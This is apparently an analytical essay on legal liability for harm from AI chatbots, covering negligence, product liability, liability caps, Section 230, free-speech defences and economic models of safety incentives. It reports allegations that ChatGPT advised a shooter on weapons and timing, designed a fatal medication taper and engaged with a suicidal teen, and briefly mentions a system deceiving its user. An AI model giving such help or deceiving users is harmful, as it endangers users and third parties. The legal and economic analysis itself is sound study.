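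California's Civil Code also supports the patient's claim. It makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and courts make exceptions only for clear reasons of policy. The company would seek the exception that the mushroom guide's publisher received in *Winter*. The court in *Garcia* found a duty without discussing that exception, so its ruling supports a claim about a single wrong answer less strongly than one about how an app treats children.

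The group in case C could rely on the condition about control, because it cannot correct or withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. But it did control the decision to publish, and a court could ask what testing the group did first.

### OpenAI's arguments about causation, misuse and duty

OpenAI's most detailed public defence to a negligence claim is its reply to the parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in November 2025 that a full reading of his chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

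*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that the negligence claims in such cases will depend on causation. In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only one. Earlier suicidal thoughts therefore weaken the parents' case but do not defeat it. The 100 referrals could help either side, because they show that a safeguard worked repeatedly, but also that the system continued the conversation despite repeatedly detecting a danger.

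OpenAI also argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT. Its terms required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, and its rules barred users from seeking help with self-harm or getting around safeguards. A court would probably give this argument limited weight, because misuse is a poor defence when the company could foresee it. Any company with a popular free chatbot can foresee that teenagers will ignore an age rule.

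In the lawsuits over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI's main difficulty is what ChatGPT allegedly told the gunman. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors say it advised him on weapons, ammunition, and the place and time that would allow the most victims. The company denies wrongdoing. It says it could not have known his plans and, according to Law360, told the court that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

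Under *McCain*, the duty depends on whether the activity creates a general risk, and a claimant need not show that the defendant foresaw a particular injury. OpenAI's stronger argument is therefore still that the gunman himself decided to shoot. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

The patient in case A avoids most of these difficulties because asking a chatbot about two medicines is an ordinary use of it. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A real lawsuit, filed against OpenAI in California in October 2026, will test some of the same points. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

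The company can still blame the patient for not asking a pharmacist. If a jury thought the patient 25% at fault, the $60,000 would fall to $45,000. At 60%, a patient in California would receive $24,000, but one in Florida would receive nothing, because a 2023 state law generally bars negligence claims by people who are more than half at fault.

The court in *Garcia* noted that a Florida claimant who did not read a product's warning, or who already knew of the risk, cannot win a claim for failure to warn. A patient who ignored the notice that the chatbot can make mistakes might therefore lose that claim, but could still argue that the company built or tested the system carelessly.

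### What the terms of use offer a free user

Most providers try to limit what a user can recover through their terms of service. The table shows the limits in four companies' American consumer terms at the start of 2026. Companies revise these terms often, so a lawyer needs the version that applied on the date of the chatbot's answer.

| Provider | Limit for a user who paid nothing | Limit for a user who paid $20 a month for a year | Where a dispute goes |
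|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 | $240 | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days |
| Anthropic | $100 | $120, because only the last six months count | Courts in San Francisco |
| Google | $200 | $240 | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
| Microsoft | $10 | $20, because only one month counts | Arbitration |

Under OpenAI's terms, a free user with a $60,000 injury would receive $100. A year's subscription costs $240 and raises the limit to only $240.

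OpenAI's terms also tell users not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Such a disclaimer can protect the company more than a liability cap, because the company can argue that relying on the answer was unreasonable. The bank in *Hedley Byrne* escaped liability with a disclaimer. Unlike a bank writing a single reference, though, a chatbot company advertises its product to the public. If the advertisements invite people to ask about their health, a term telling them not to rely on the answers is much less convincing.

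Age limits also help a company argue that a user misused its chatbot. OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 and requires a parent's permission until 18, while Anthropic requires users to be adults. But these limits also show that the company considered younger users, which makes it harder to argue that it could not foresee them using the chatbot.

Arbitration sends the claim to a private decision-maker instead of a judge and jury. It usually stops users from suing as a group and produces no public precedent, though it does not reduce the patient's loss. Federal law generally requires American courts to enforce arbitration clauses.

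The terms bind only users who accepted them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce a website's arbitration clause because the notice of the terms was in tiny grey type that users could easily miss. Someone who uses a chatbot without opening an account has a similar argument. A patient could also argue that OpenAI's cap on its liability "under these terms" does not cover a claim for bodily injury, because that claim arises under tort law.

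### When courts refuse to enforce the terms

The leading American case on waivers for important services, *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), was brought against a charity hospital. Before the hospital would admit him, Hugo Tunkl had to sign a form giving up any claim for its staff's negligence, as long as the hospital had chosen them carefully. He later sued over his treatment by two doctors, and the California Supreme Court held that the waiver was void because it affected the public interest.

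The court listed six features of an agreement that a court may refuse to enforce for this reason. An agreement need not have all of them:

- the business is of a type generally thought suitable for public regulation;
- the service is of great importance to the public, and often a practical necessity;
- the provider offers it to anyone who meets certain standards;
- the provider has much greater bargaining power;
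- the terms are standard, and users cannot pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence;
- the user comes under the provider's control and is exposed to its carelessness.

A free chatbot fits the third, fourth and fifth features well. Its provider serves almost anyone on terms that nobody can negotiate, and a paid plan adds functions but hardly any extra protection. The second and sixth features are harder to show for the patient in case A, who could have telephoned a pharmacist and was never under the company's control as Tunkl was under the hospital's. California courts regularly uphold waivers for gyms and sports, which they consider optional. A chatbot that a company offers for health questions and connects to medical records is more like the hospital than one that mostly writes emails.

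Florida's courts are more willing to enforce waivers, even for free services. In *Sanislo v. Give Kids the World* (2015), a charity gave a holiday to the family of a seriously ill child, and the mother was injured when a wheelchair lift collapsed. She and her husband had signed a release, and the Florida Supreme Court enforced it even though it did not mention negligence. A chatbot company would cite this decision, but a family signing a form for a holiday probably reads it more carefully than a user who clicks through terms.

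Strict product liability lets the patient avoid the cap. Under section 18 of the Third Restatement, a contract term cannot reduce a valid claim against the distributor of a new product for harm to a person. Even if the company was plainly careless, a ruling that the chatbot is a product could be worth $59,900 to the patient, the difference between the loss and the cap.

European law is simpler because Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive forbids companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person. A $100 cap in a provider's terms therefore has no effect on a claim under the directive.

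In British law too, a trader cannot use a contract term or a notice to exclude or restrict liability for death or personal injury resulting from negligence (Consumer Rights Act 2015, section 65). Because the section covers notices as well as contracts, it doesn't matter whether a free user gave anything of value for the service. The section binds only traders, so the non-profit group in case C might be able to rely on the disclaimer in its licence.

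The taxpayer has less protection, because section 65 does not cover financial loss. A British court would ask whether the cap was unfair under section 62, meaning that it created a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment, contrary to good faith. It may matter that the service is free, because a company that charges nothing can more reasonably refuse to insure its users against tax penalties. It cannot exclude liability for injuries caused by its negligence, whatever it charges.

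### People who never accepted the terms

A person who never used the chatbot has not agreed to a liability cap or an arbitration clause. The families of the people shot at Florida State University and the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, are in this position. Victims and families in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge have also sued OpenAI over a mass shooting in February 2026. OpenAI has acknowledged banning the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. In September it filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

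These claimants are not bound by the terms, but they have more trouble proving that the company owed them a duty. Courts are reluctant to make one person responsible for another's crime, and the company had no dealings with the victims. A user who relied on a wrong answer has a clearer claim, but the terms count against it.

Bereaved relatives of a user are harder to classify. In California, a wrongful death claim belongs to the relatives themselves, so an arbitration clause that the dead person accepted usually does not bind them. In *Daniels v. Sunrise Senior Living* (2013), a daughter did not have to arbitrate her own claim over her mother's death in a care home. A negligence waiver that the dead person signed can still defeat such a claim. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old who drowned in a scuba class had signed one, and it barred his parents' lawsuit because he had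 accepted the risk. In Florida, an arbitration clause that the dead person signed also binds the relatives.

If the user was a child, the terms may not matter. In most states a minor can cancel a contract, so a company that lets 14-year-olds use its chatbot cannot rely on its liability cap.

### Section 230 and answers that a company's own system writes

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main legal shield for American websites. It bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". In the standard example, which Reason gives, a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible rather than Meta.

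The word "another" in section 230 is the problem for chatbot companies. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composed the painkiller answer is surely responsible at least in part. The law professor Eugene Volokh takes this view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), which discusses why section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

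Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, disagrees. He told Fortune (2025) that courts would probably continue to extend the protection as far as they could, and noted that some have protected companies whose algorithms treat all content alike. This argument has some force when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but little when the chatbot invented the error.

Two March 2026 rulings about Facebook advertisements illustrate the distinction. In *Bouck*, the court refused to apply section 230 because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the advertisements' text. In *Suddeth*, the court applied section 230 because the claimants complained about how Facebook's algorithms spread advertisements, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. Katten's *Kattison Avenue* (2026) reports that the *Bouck* court said Meta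 would have no protection if its tools "literally" generated the images and text.

That reasoning would cover nearly everything a chatbot writes. But *Bouck* was a pleading-stage ruling, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out. The court later dismissed the case because federal securities law overrode the claims.

Google argued for dismissal of Robby Starbuck's defamation claim on three main grounds. As Judge Meghan Adams records in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), it said he had not shown damage, publication to anyone else or the degree of fault the law requires for a public figure. It also accepted, for that motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Section 230 was not among its main arguments, though a company with a strong section 230 defence would normally have used it at that point.

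Another ruling makes the shield less valuable even where it might apply. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that Meta could not immediately appeal when a trial judge refused it protection under section 230. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticises the decision for exposing small services as well as large ones to long and costly lawsuits. If a patient sues and the company loses this argument early, it may have to hand over documents and face a trial before a higher court considers the argument, which gives it a reason to settle.

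European law also protects hosts of other people's content, and providers there face a similar difficulty. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, contained false claims about two publishers, and a Munich court has temporarily barred Google from repeating them. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content.

### Free speech as a defence

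The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through awards of damages. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output.

The court accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, just as the US Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom a state law stopped from buying beer. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company compared its characters to those in video games, which the Constitution protects, but the court said the company had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech. The court drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when they leave a decision to an AI system. The court was "not prepared"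 to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

The court left open whether chatbots have free-speech protection, though many accounts treat its decision as a ruling that they have none. Because the case settled, the court will never answer that question there. Another Florida court may do so soon, because the widow of a man killed at Florida State University has argued that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

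Even if chatbot output is speech, the patient could still win, because the Constitution does not stop courts from holding doctors and lawyers liable for careless advice, which is also given in words. The harder question is whether an answer to one user counts as advice or as publication, the same issue as in the dispute over *Winter*.

The two shields are also hard to use together, because section 230 protects a company from liability for someone else's words, while the First Amendment defence is easiest to make for the company's own. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own protected expression, section 230 does not cover them. A chatbot company can partly avoid this conflict by basing its First Amendment defence on its users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did.

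Supplying a chatbot commercially does not directly weaken either shield, Section 230 or the First Amendment. Section 230 has no test for whether a service is commercial, and its definition of an online service includes those run by libraries and schools. The First Amendment protects newspapers and films sold for profit, so advertisements in a chatbot do not remove protection from its answers. But speech that proposes a sale gets less protection, and none if it is misleading. A company's claim that its chatbot gives safe medical answers is therefore easier to punish than the answers themselves, which is another reason for the states to concentrate on marketing.

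### The $60,000 injury under the terms in case A

The table assumes that the company in case A uses OpenAI's $100 liability cap, and that the patient accepted it and bears no blame. It shows the most the patient could recover after proving each claim.

| Where the patient lives | Claim | Does the cap apply? | Most the patient can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Negligence | Uncertain; the patient would rely on *Tunkl* | $100 or $60,000 |
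| Florida | Negligence | Probably, if the patient clearly accepted it | $100 |
| A US state whose courts treat the chatbot as a product | Strict product liability | No, where courts follow section 18 of the Third Restatement | $60,000 |
| An EU country that has transposed the directive | Strict product liability | No | $60,000 |
| United Kingdom | Negligence | No | $60,000 |

A cap can save the company money even if a court might strike it down. If a Californian patient has a 40% chance of proving negligence, the claim is worth $24,000 on average without a cap, before legal costs. A 50% chance that the court will enforce the cap reduces that to about $12,000, and many lawyers would decline the case. The clause gives the company no such advantage over a patient in Munich or Manchester.

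## Comparing what each classification leads a lab to do about safety

A court that decides one patient's $60,000 claim also affects what companies spend on preventing later injuries. A company that answers millions of medical questions has to decide whether to answer them and how carefully.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell separated these two decisions into the level of care, meaning the precautions a person takes each time they do something, and the level of activity, meaning how much of it they do. A driver who keeps to the speed limit is careful, but will still cause more accidents driving 20,000 miles a year than 5,000. Under negligence, the careful driver pays for none of those accidents and has no legal reason to drive less. Under strict liability, the driver pays for all of them and will skip a trip that is worth less than the risk it creates.

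For a chatbot, care includes testing and safeguards, and activity is the number of medical questions it answers. In negligence cases, courts look almost entirely at care. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that under current law, reasonable care does not require a company to refrain from building or releasing an AI system.

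### An invented year of medication questions

Suppose the company in case A answers 100 million questions about medicines a year. Two answers in every million lead to a serious injury, and each injury costs $60,000. That makes 200 injuries and $12 million of harm.

The company could add a check against a database of drug interactions, which costs $4 million a year and halves the harm to $6 million. It does not prevent every injury, because some depend on the user's dose or other illnesses. The company could also pay pharmacists to review doubtful answers, which costs another $5 million but saves only $3 million by halving the remaining harm.

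In his survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell defines the best level of care as the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, or *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Here *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm if one happens. The total per question is 12 cents with no safeguard, 10 cents with the database check and 12 cents with both safeguards, so by this standard the company should add only the database check.

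Later safeguards often achieve less for the same money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that the cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety training data. If that power were one half, a company would need four times as much data to halve that cost and sixteen times as much to cut it to a quarter.

The result also depends on what a court counts as harm. The $60,000 covers treatment and lost earnings but not pain. Once the database check is in place, the pharmacists' review would prevent 50 injuries for $5 million, or $100,000 each. If courts added more than $40,000 to each award for pain, the review would also be worth paying for.

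Without liability, neither safeguard saves the company money unless it fears for its reputation. Users bear the whole $12 million. Under negligence, a court would call the company careless for omitting a check that costs $4 million and saves $6 million, so the company adds it and users bear the remaining $6 million. Under strict liability, the company adds the same check to reduce its own bill, but pays the remaining $6 million itself.

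So both rules lead the company to take the same care. They differ in who bears the remaining harm, and this affects whether the company answers at all. Suppose each question brings in 5 cents. In Case A the company shows no advertisements beside health questions, so the 5 cents stands for the advertising and subscription income it would lose if people with such questions went elsewhere. The figure is generous, since in August ChatGPT's advertising was earning less than a dollar a year per weekly user.

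Under negligence, the company spends 4 cents on each question and keeps 1 cent. Under strict liability, each question costs it 10 cents, which is more than the 5 cents it takes in, so it stops answering.

If an answer is worth 50 cents to the user, stopping wastes 40 cents a question, or $40 million a year. If it is worth only 8 cents, each answer does 2 cents more harm than good once the cost of the check is included, and stopping saves $2 million a year. But the company makes the same decision in both cases, because it considers its own 5 cents and not the value to the user. (I have treated the 5 cents as money that moves between businesses: if the advertisements themselves created more than 2 cents of new value, the 8-cent answer would be worth giving.)

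### Why a free provider cannot pass on the cost

Shavell's 1980 article proposes strict liability as a solution for businesses that charge. A restaurant that is strictly liable for food poisoning adds the expected cost to the price of a meal, so customers pay the true cost and buy the right number of meals, even if they don't know how risky the food is.

Users of a free chatbot who value an answer at 50 cents would gladly pay 5 cents to keep getting one, but the company has no price it can raise to collect the money. It could restrict medication questions to its paid plan, where a $20 monthly fee would cover 200 questions at 10 cents each. People who could not afford the plan would then lose the answers, and some of them may be the people who find it hardest to see a doctor.

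Shavell found that under negligence, customers who know the risk still buy the right amount because they mentally add the risk to the price. This does not fully hold for a free service, because a well-informed user would count the 6 cents of remaining risk but not the 4 cents the company spends on the check. That user would still ask when the answer was worth only 8 cents, which is less than the combined 10 cents. A user who underestimates the risk would ask even more often.

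In Tsoy's economic model, businesses pay a developer more for access to a safer AI model, so the developer gains from safety even if it is not liable for accidents. It may still invest too little in safety, because its customers keep part of the benefit. Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, but very strict ones could drive the developer out of the market.

### How strict product liability is in practice

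American product liability is usually less strict than the model assumes because, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes, it has drifted towards negligence for design defects and inadequate warnings. *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) describes one common test, under which the safer design must not be prohibitively expensive.

A patient could use that test against a company that had no database check, but it would be much harder to use against one that had the check and no pharmacists, since the pharmacists cost more than they save. The company with the check might then pay little of the remaining $6 million, and its cost would be close to 4 cents a question. In the United States, a ruling that chatbots are products may therefore do less to make companies refuse questions than the 10-cent figure suggests. Under the EU directive, the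 test is what safety a person is entitled to expect, so the company could have to pay for more of the remaining injuries.

Negligence may also be weaker than the model assumes. The check prevents exactly half of the injuries, so a patient with only statistical evidence would narrowly fail to prove causation, and a careless company would pay nothing. Shavell's survey describes this problem and an alternative, making the defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. A company without the check would then pay half of $12 million, which is more than the check costs, so it would add the check.

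### When most victims never claim

Suppose only one injured user in ten recovers any money. The others may not realise that the answer caused the injury, or may find that no lawyer will take a case with a $100 cap. Strict liability then costs a company with no safeguards $1.2 million a year. The database check would reduce that by $600,000, which is less than the check's $4 million cost. A negligence rule gives the company no more reason to add the check, because the most it can lose by being careless is also $1.2 million. Under strict liability, the check pays for itself only if at least two-thirds of victims recover.

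A claim rate of one in ten is high compared with medicine. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared New York hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims. Reviewers identified 280 patients injured by negligent treatment, and only eight had filed a claim. At that rate, the company would pay less than $350,000 a year even if every claim succeeded.

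The standard economic remedy is to multiply the damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If one victim in ten recovers, each one who does should receive ten times the loss, or $600,000. The company then again owes $12 million without the check and $6 million with it. Calandrillo (2012) agrees that such awards should not require outrageous conduct, but warns that very large awards based only on moral offence can deter too much and raise prices.

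Tenfold damages under strict liability would bring back the 10-cent cost, and the company would again stop answering. Under negligence, they would give it a reason to add the check and keep answering, because a careful company would still pay no damages. Negligence with tenfold damages therefore looks like the better combination for a free service, if courts rarely make mistakes. If they wrongly found the careful company negligent in a quarter of the ten claims a year, it would pay an average of $1.5 million a year. Its cost would rise to 5.5 cents a question, and it would stop answering.

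American law does not currently work this way, because punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness. With a total of $600,000, the punitive part would be nine times the loss, just below the tenfold ratio that the Supreme Court discouraged in *State Farm v. Campbell*. At the rate in the New York study, the multiplier would be 35, which would almost certainly be too high.

Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages punish the right people when the defendant is a company. Shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees who were at fault. Customers of a free chatbot pay nothing, so the damages would probably affect them through lost answers or features.

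Shavell's survey cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. If every victim sued under strict liability after the company had added the check, legal costs would be about $6 million, while the check produces a net benefit of only $2 million. The lawsuits would not be worth bringing for their effect on care alone, although people who received compensation might reasonably consider them worthwhile. Under negligence, a company that could easily prove it had the check would face fewer lawsuits.

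### Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Weil wants punitive damages for a different reason. Some AI disasters could be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and after human extinction nobody could sue. Weil explains in Noema that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid making the harm worse.

Weil proposes charging labs for these risks before a disaster happens. When an AI system causes a smaller injury related to an uninsurable danger, courts would add punitive damages for that danger. In a simplified example, a flaw creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. If the flaw also leads to ten successful lawsuits a year, courts could add $100,000 in punitive damages to each.

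This would add little to the painkiller case. In Weil's framework, the extra damages apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. A drug database does nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe. The extra damages would more plausibly apply if a system had deliberately deceived its user.

Weil also proposes strict liability and suggests that courts could impose it under an existing rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. That rule covers uncommon activities, and it is not obvious how a court would apply it to systems that few companies train but more than a billion people use. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that it should not matter how common an activity is.

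Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to Weil's punitive damages:

- they would be unprecedented, might violate the constitutional right to due process and would require a major change across tort law;
- smaller injuries that are related to the uninsurable risks might be hard to find;
- courts would estimate the relationship inconsistently and without all the available information;
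- companies would receive such an unclear signal that they might prefer to invest in lawyers.

The last objection seems the most serious, because the proposal is meant to change what companies do before a disaster. Trout would instead make developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on surveys of experts about the risk. A fee gives a clearer signal, but like Weil's plan, it depends on experts' ability to estimate the probability of events that have never happened.

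Weil concedes that the plan would not work well if disasters came without smaller warnings. A company might also learn to prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Even so, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects the view that liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate.

### Refusing, relabelling and giving the model away

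A professional standard of care could lead the company to give better answers or to refuse to answer. Suppose a court held it to a pharmacist's standard and decided that this required both safeguards. Complying would cost $9 million, and using only the database check would cost $10 million ($4 million for the check and $6 million in damages). The company would therefore rather comply than use only the check. But complying would cost 9 cents a question and each question brings in only 5 cents, so the company would lose money either way and would rather refuse to answer.

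The table shows the costs per question if the company answers. The tenfold awards assume that courts make no mistakes.

| Rule | Safeguards the company would choose | Company's cost | Harm without compensation | Does it answer for 5 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | 0 | 12 cents | Yes |
| Negligence | Database check | 4 cents | 6 cents | Yes |
| Strict liability | Database check | 10 cents | 0 | No |
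| Negligence or strict liability, if one victim in ten recovers | None | 1.2 cents | 10.8 cents | Yes |
| Negligence, if one in ten recovers tenfold damages | Database check | 4 cents | 6 cents | Yes |
| Strict liability, if one in ten recovers tenfold damages | Database check | 10 cents | 5.4 cents | No |
| Professional standard that requires both safeguards | Both | 9 cents | 3 cents | No |

These figures assume that costs rise in proportion to the number of questions, but much of the cost of a database check is fixed. A company with a billion questions a year might therefore spend well under 4 cents on each, while a small competitor might spend more. The same rule could lead a small company to refuse questions that a large one still answers.

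Instead of having its chatbot refuse questions, a company could also try to avoid a professional's duties by calling the answers "general information" and telling users to consult a pharmacist. This disclaimer costs almost nothing and lowers the standard of care if a court accepts it, but it prevents injuries only if some users do consult a pharmacist. A court that wanted safer answers would have to look beyond the label to what the chatbot does and what the company's advertising encourages.

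Per-violation penalties under a consumer statute have a similar weakness. If a state sues because the company advertised its drug answers as reliable, the company's cheapest response is to stop advertising them that way. The number of injuries stays at 200, unless the more honest advertising makes users more cautious. Florida's attorney general is seeking a law with a wider range of remedies for chatbots that take part in crimes, including heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. A monitor could check the safeguards directly.

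An exemption for non-commercial suppliers, such as the one for open-source software in the EU directive, creates a different incentive. A lab could avoid the 10-cent cost by leaving medical questions to a non-profit that publishes open weights. Suppose the company refuses all 100 million questions, and half of them go to a free model that people run at home without a database check. At two injuries per million, 100 people are hurt and the harm is $6 million. The harm would be the same if the company had answered every question with the check, but in this case probably nobody is liable.

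The exemption is unlikely to be any lab's main reason for publishing its weights, since the lab would give up control of the model and much of the revenue. A company that published weights to promote its other products might still count as commercial. But the exemption could affect where a lab releases a risky feature. Courts can limit this problem by considering who benefits from the non-profit's work.

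### Evidence from medicine

Medicine provides the best evidence on whether liability makes people more careful, because American states changed their malpractice laws at different times, which lets researchers compare states.

Some of the care that liability encourages appears wasteful. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied elderly patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. In states that had directly limited doctors' liability, hospital spending fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used an American military health system rule that lets active-duty patients sue over treatment in civilian hospitals but not in military ones. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

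Other researchers have found that liability does prevent injuries. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, examined five states that limited damages in the mid-2000s. Preventable injuries gradually became more common in those states' hospitals than in states that made no such change. The two sets of results are compatible, because doctors could order useless tests for heart patients and still take more care to prevent infections. But together they give little reason to be sure that more liability means more safety.

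The most relevant study for the professional standard is *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016). It compared states that changed the standard of care they required of doctors, often from local custom to national practice. Quality seemed to improve where the new standard required better care, but limits on damages had no clear effect. This suggests that the standard of care a court applies to a chatbot company could matter more than the amount of damages it awards.

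Liability can also affect what companies invent. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore found that average liability costs led American manufacturers to spend about 15% more on research, relative to sales. Very high liability costs reduced research spending.

A supplier may withdraw from a market even if it usually wins in court. In the late 1980s and 1990s, patients sued DuPont over jaw implants that another firm had made with its Teflon. The implant maker went bankrupt, and although DuPont won most of the cases, it and other suppliers became unwilling to sell materials for implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices and found that implant patents fell by roughly a third. A model developer that earned very little from each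 health app might likewise become unwilling to supply them.

Childhood vaccines show the effect on activity most clearly. After a wave of lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine, only one company still made it in the United States by the end of 1985. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates injured children without proof of fault. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease it prevents, pays for the fund. Manufacturers can add the tax to the price of a vaccine, but a free chatbot has no price, so a levy would have to come out of its 5 cents. A similar fund for medical chatbots might need public money.

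None of these results transfers directly to AI. Doctors often earn more when they order more tests, and insurance usually covers the damages they owe, so their incentives differ from those of a company that gives free answers and may pay for its own mistakes.

### What companies changed after lawsuits

Character Technologies announced new safety measures for younger users in October 2024, the same week Megan Garcia sued it. In December, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In late October 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and it limited their time on these chats until the ban took effect in November.

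The lawsuits probably influenced the timing of the first two announcements, which came soon after them, though the company must have been working on some of the changes already. The ban is harder to attribute to them because it came a year after Garcia sued and five months after the court let her case proceed. By then the Federal Trade Commission was investigating chatbots, the Senate had held a hearing, and seven states had introduced chatbot bills that year. Just one day before the ban, two senators had proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors.

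Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* credits Garcia's lawsuit and similar cases with encouraging those bills. The organisation advised her lawyers, so it has an interest in making this claim, but Garcia did testify at the Senate hearing. If the claim is right, the lawsuit changed the company's behaviour partly through publicity and politics, which a model based on damages leaves out.

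OpenAI's changes followed a similar pattern. Adam Raine's parents sued in late August 2025, and about a week later the company announced parental controls, which it released at the end of September. A week is very little time to design these controls, so the lawsuit may have affected the announcement date more than the decision to build them. In August 2026 OpenAI added a version for teenagers. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026), the teen version suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours and lets parents set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. It applies to anyone OpenAI's system judges to be under 18, whatever birth date they gave.

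That release came two months after Florida sued, but also in the same month that Meta reached a large settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of social media. Bernard and Hendrix describe the settlement as a landmark, and it might have prompted a similar release from a company that had never been sued. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, when it does not appear to have faced a wrongful-death suit over those characters. To isolate the effect of lawsuits, researchers would need to compare several companies that had been sued with several that had not, and there are probably too few large chatbot companies for a convincing study.

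These changes mainly protect children. The evidence so far does not show companies refusing to answer adults' medical questions. In October 2025 OpenAI revised its usage policies, which forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. When some news reports said ChatGPT would no longer give health advice, OpenAI replied that the rule was not new and that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. The policy may help the company blame users who rely on the answers, but it did not make the answers safer.

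OpenAI then introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It had presumably planned the wider July release before it knew of Scott Winters's lawsuit, but it evidently did not expect liability to cost more than the service was worth.

A rule of evidence may affect how quickly companies fix a problem. American courts generally do not let claimants use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage improvements. But since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California has allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. If a San Francisco court treats ChatGPT as a product, claimants could use a safeguard that OpenAI added later as evidence against the company. The California Supreme Court thought that a mass producer would not leave a product dangerous just to avoid creating such evidence, since that would invite more lawsuits.

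### Insurance

Insurance can weaken a company's reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for the injuries. But if the insurer can see whether the company has a database check, it can charge $6 million a year with the check and $12 million without it, before adding its own costs. The company then saves $6 million by spending $4 million on the check, as it would without insurance. According to Shavell's survey, the incentive weakens when the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is.

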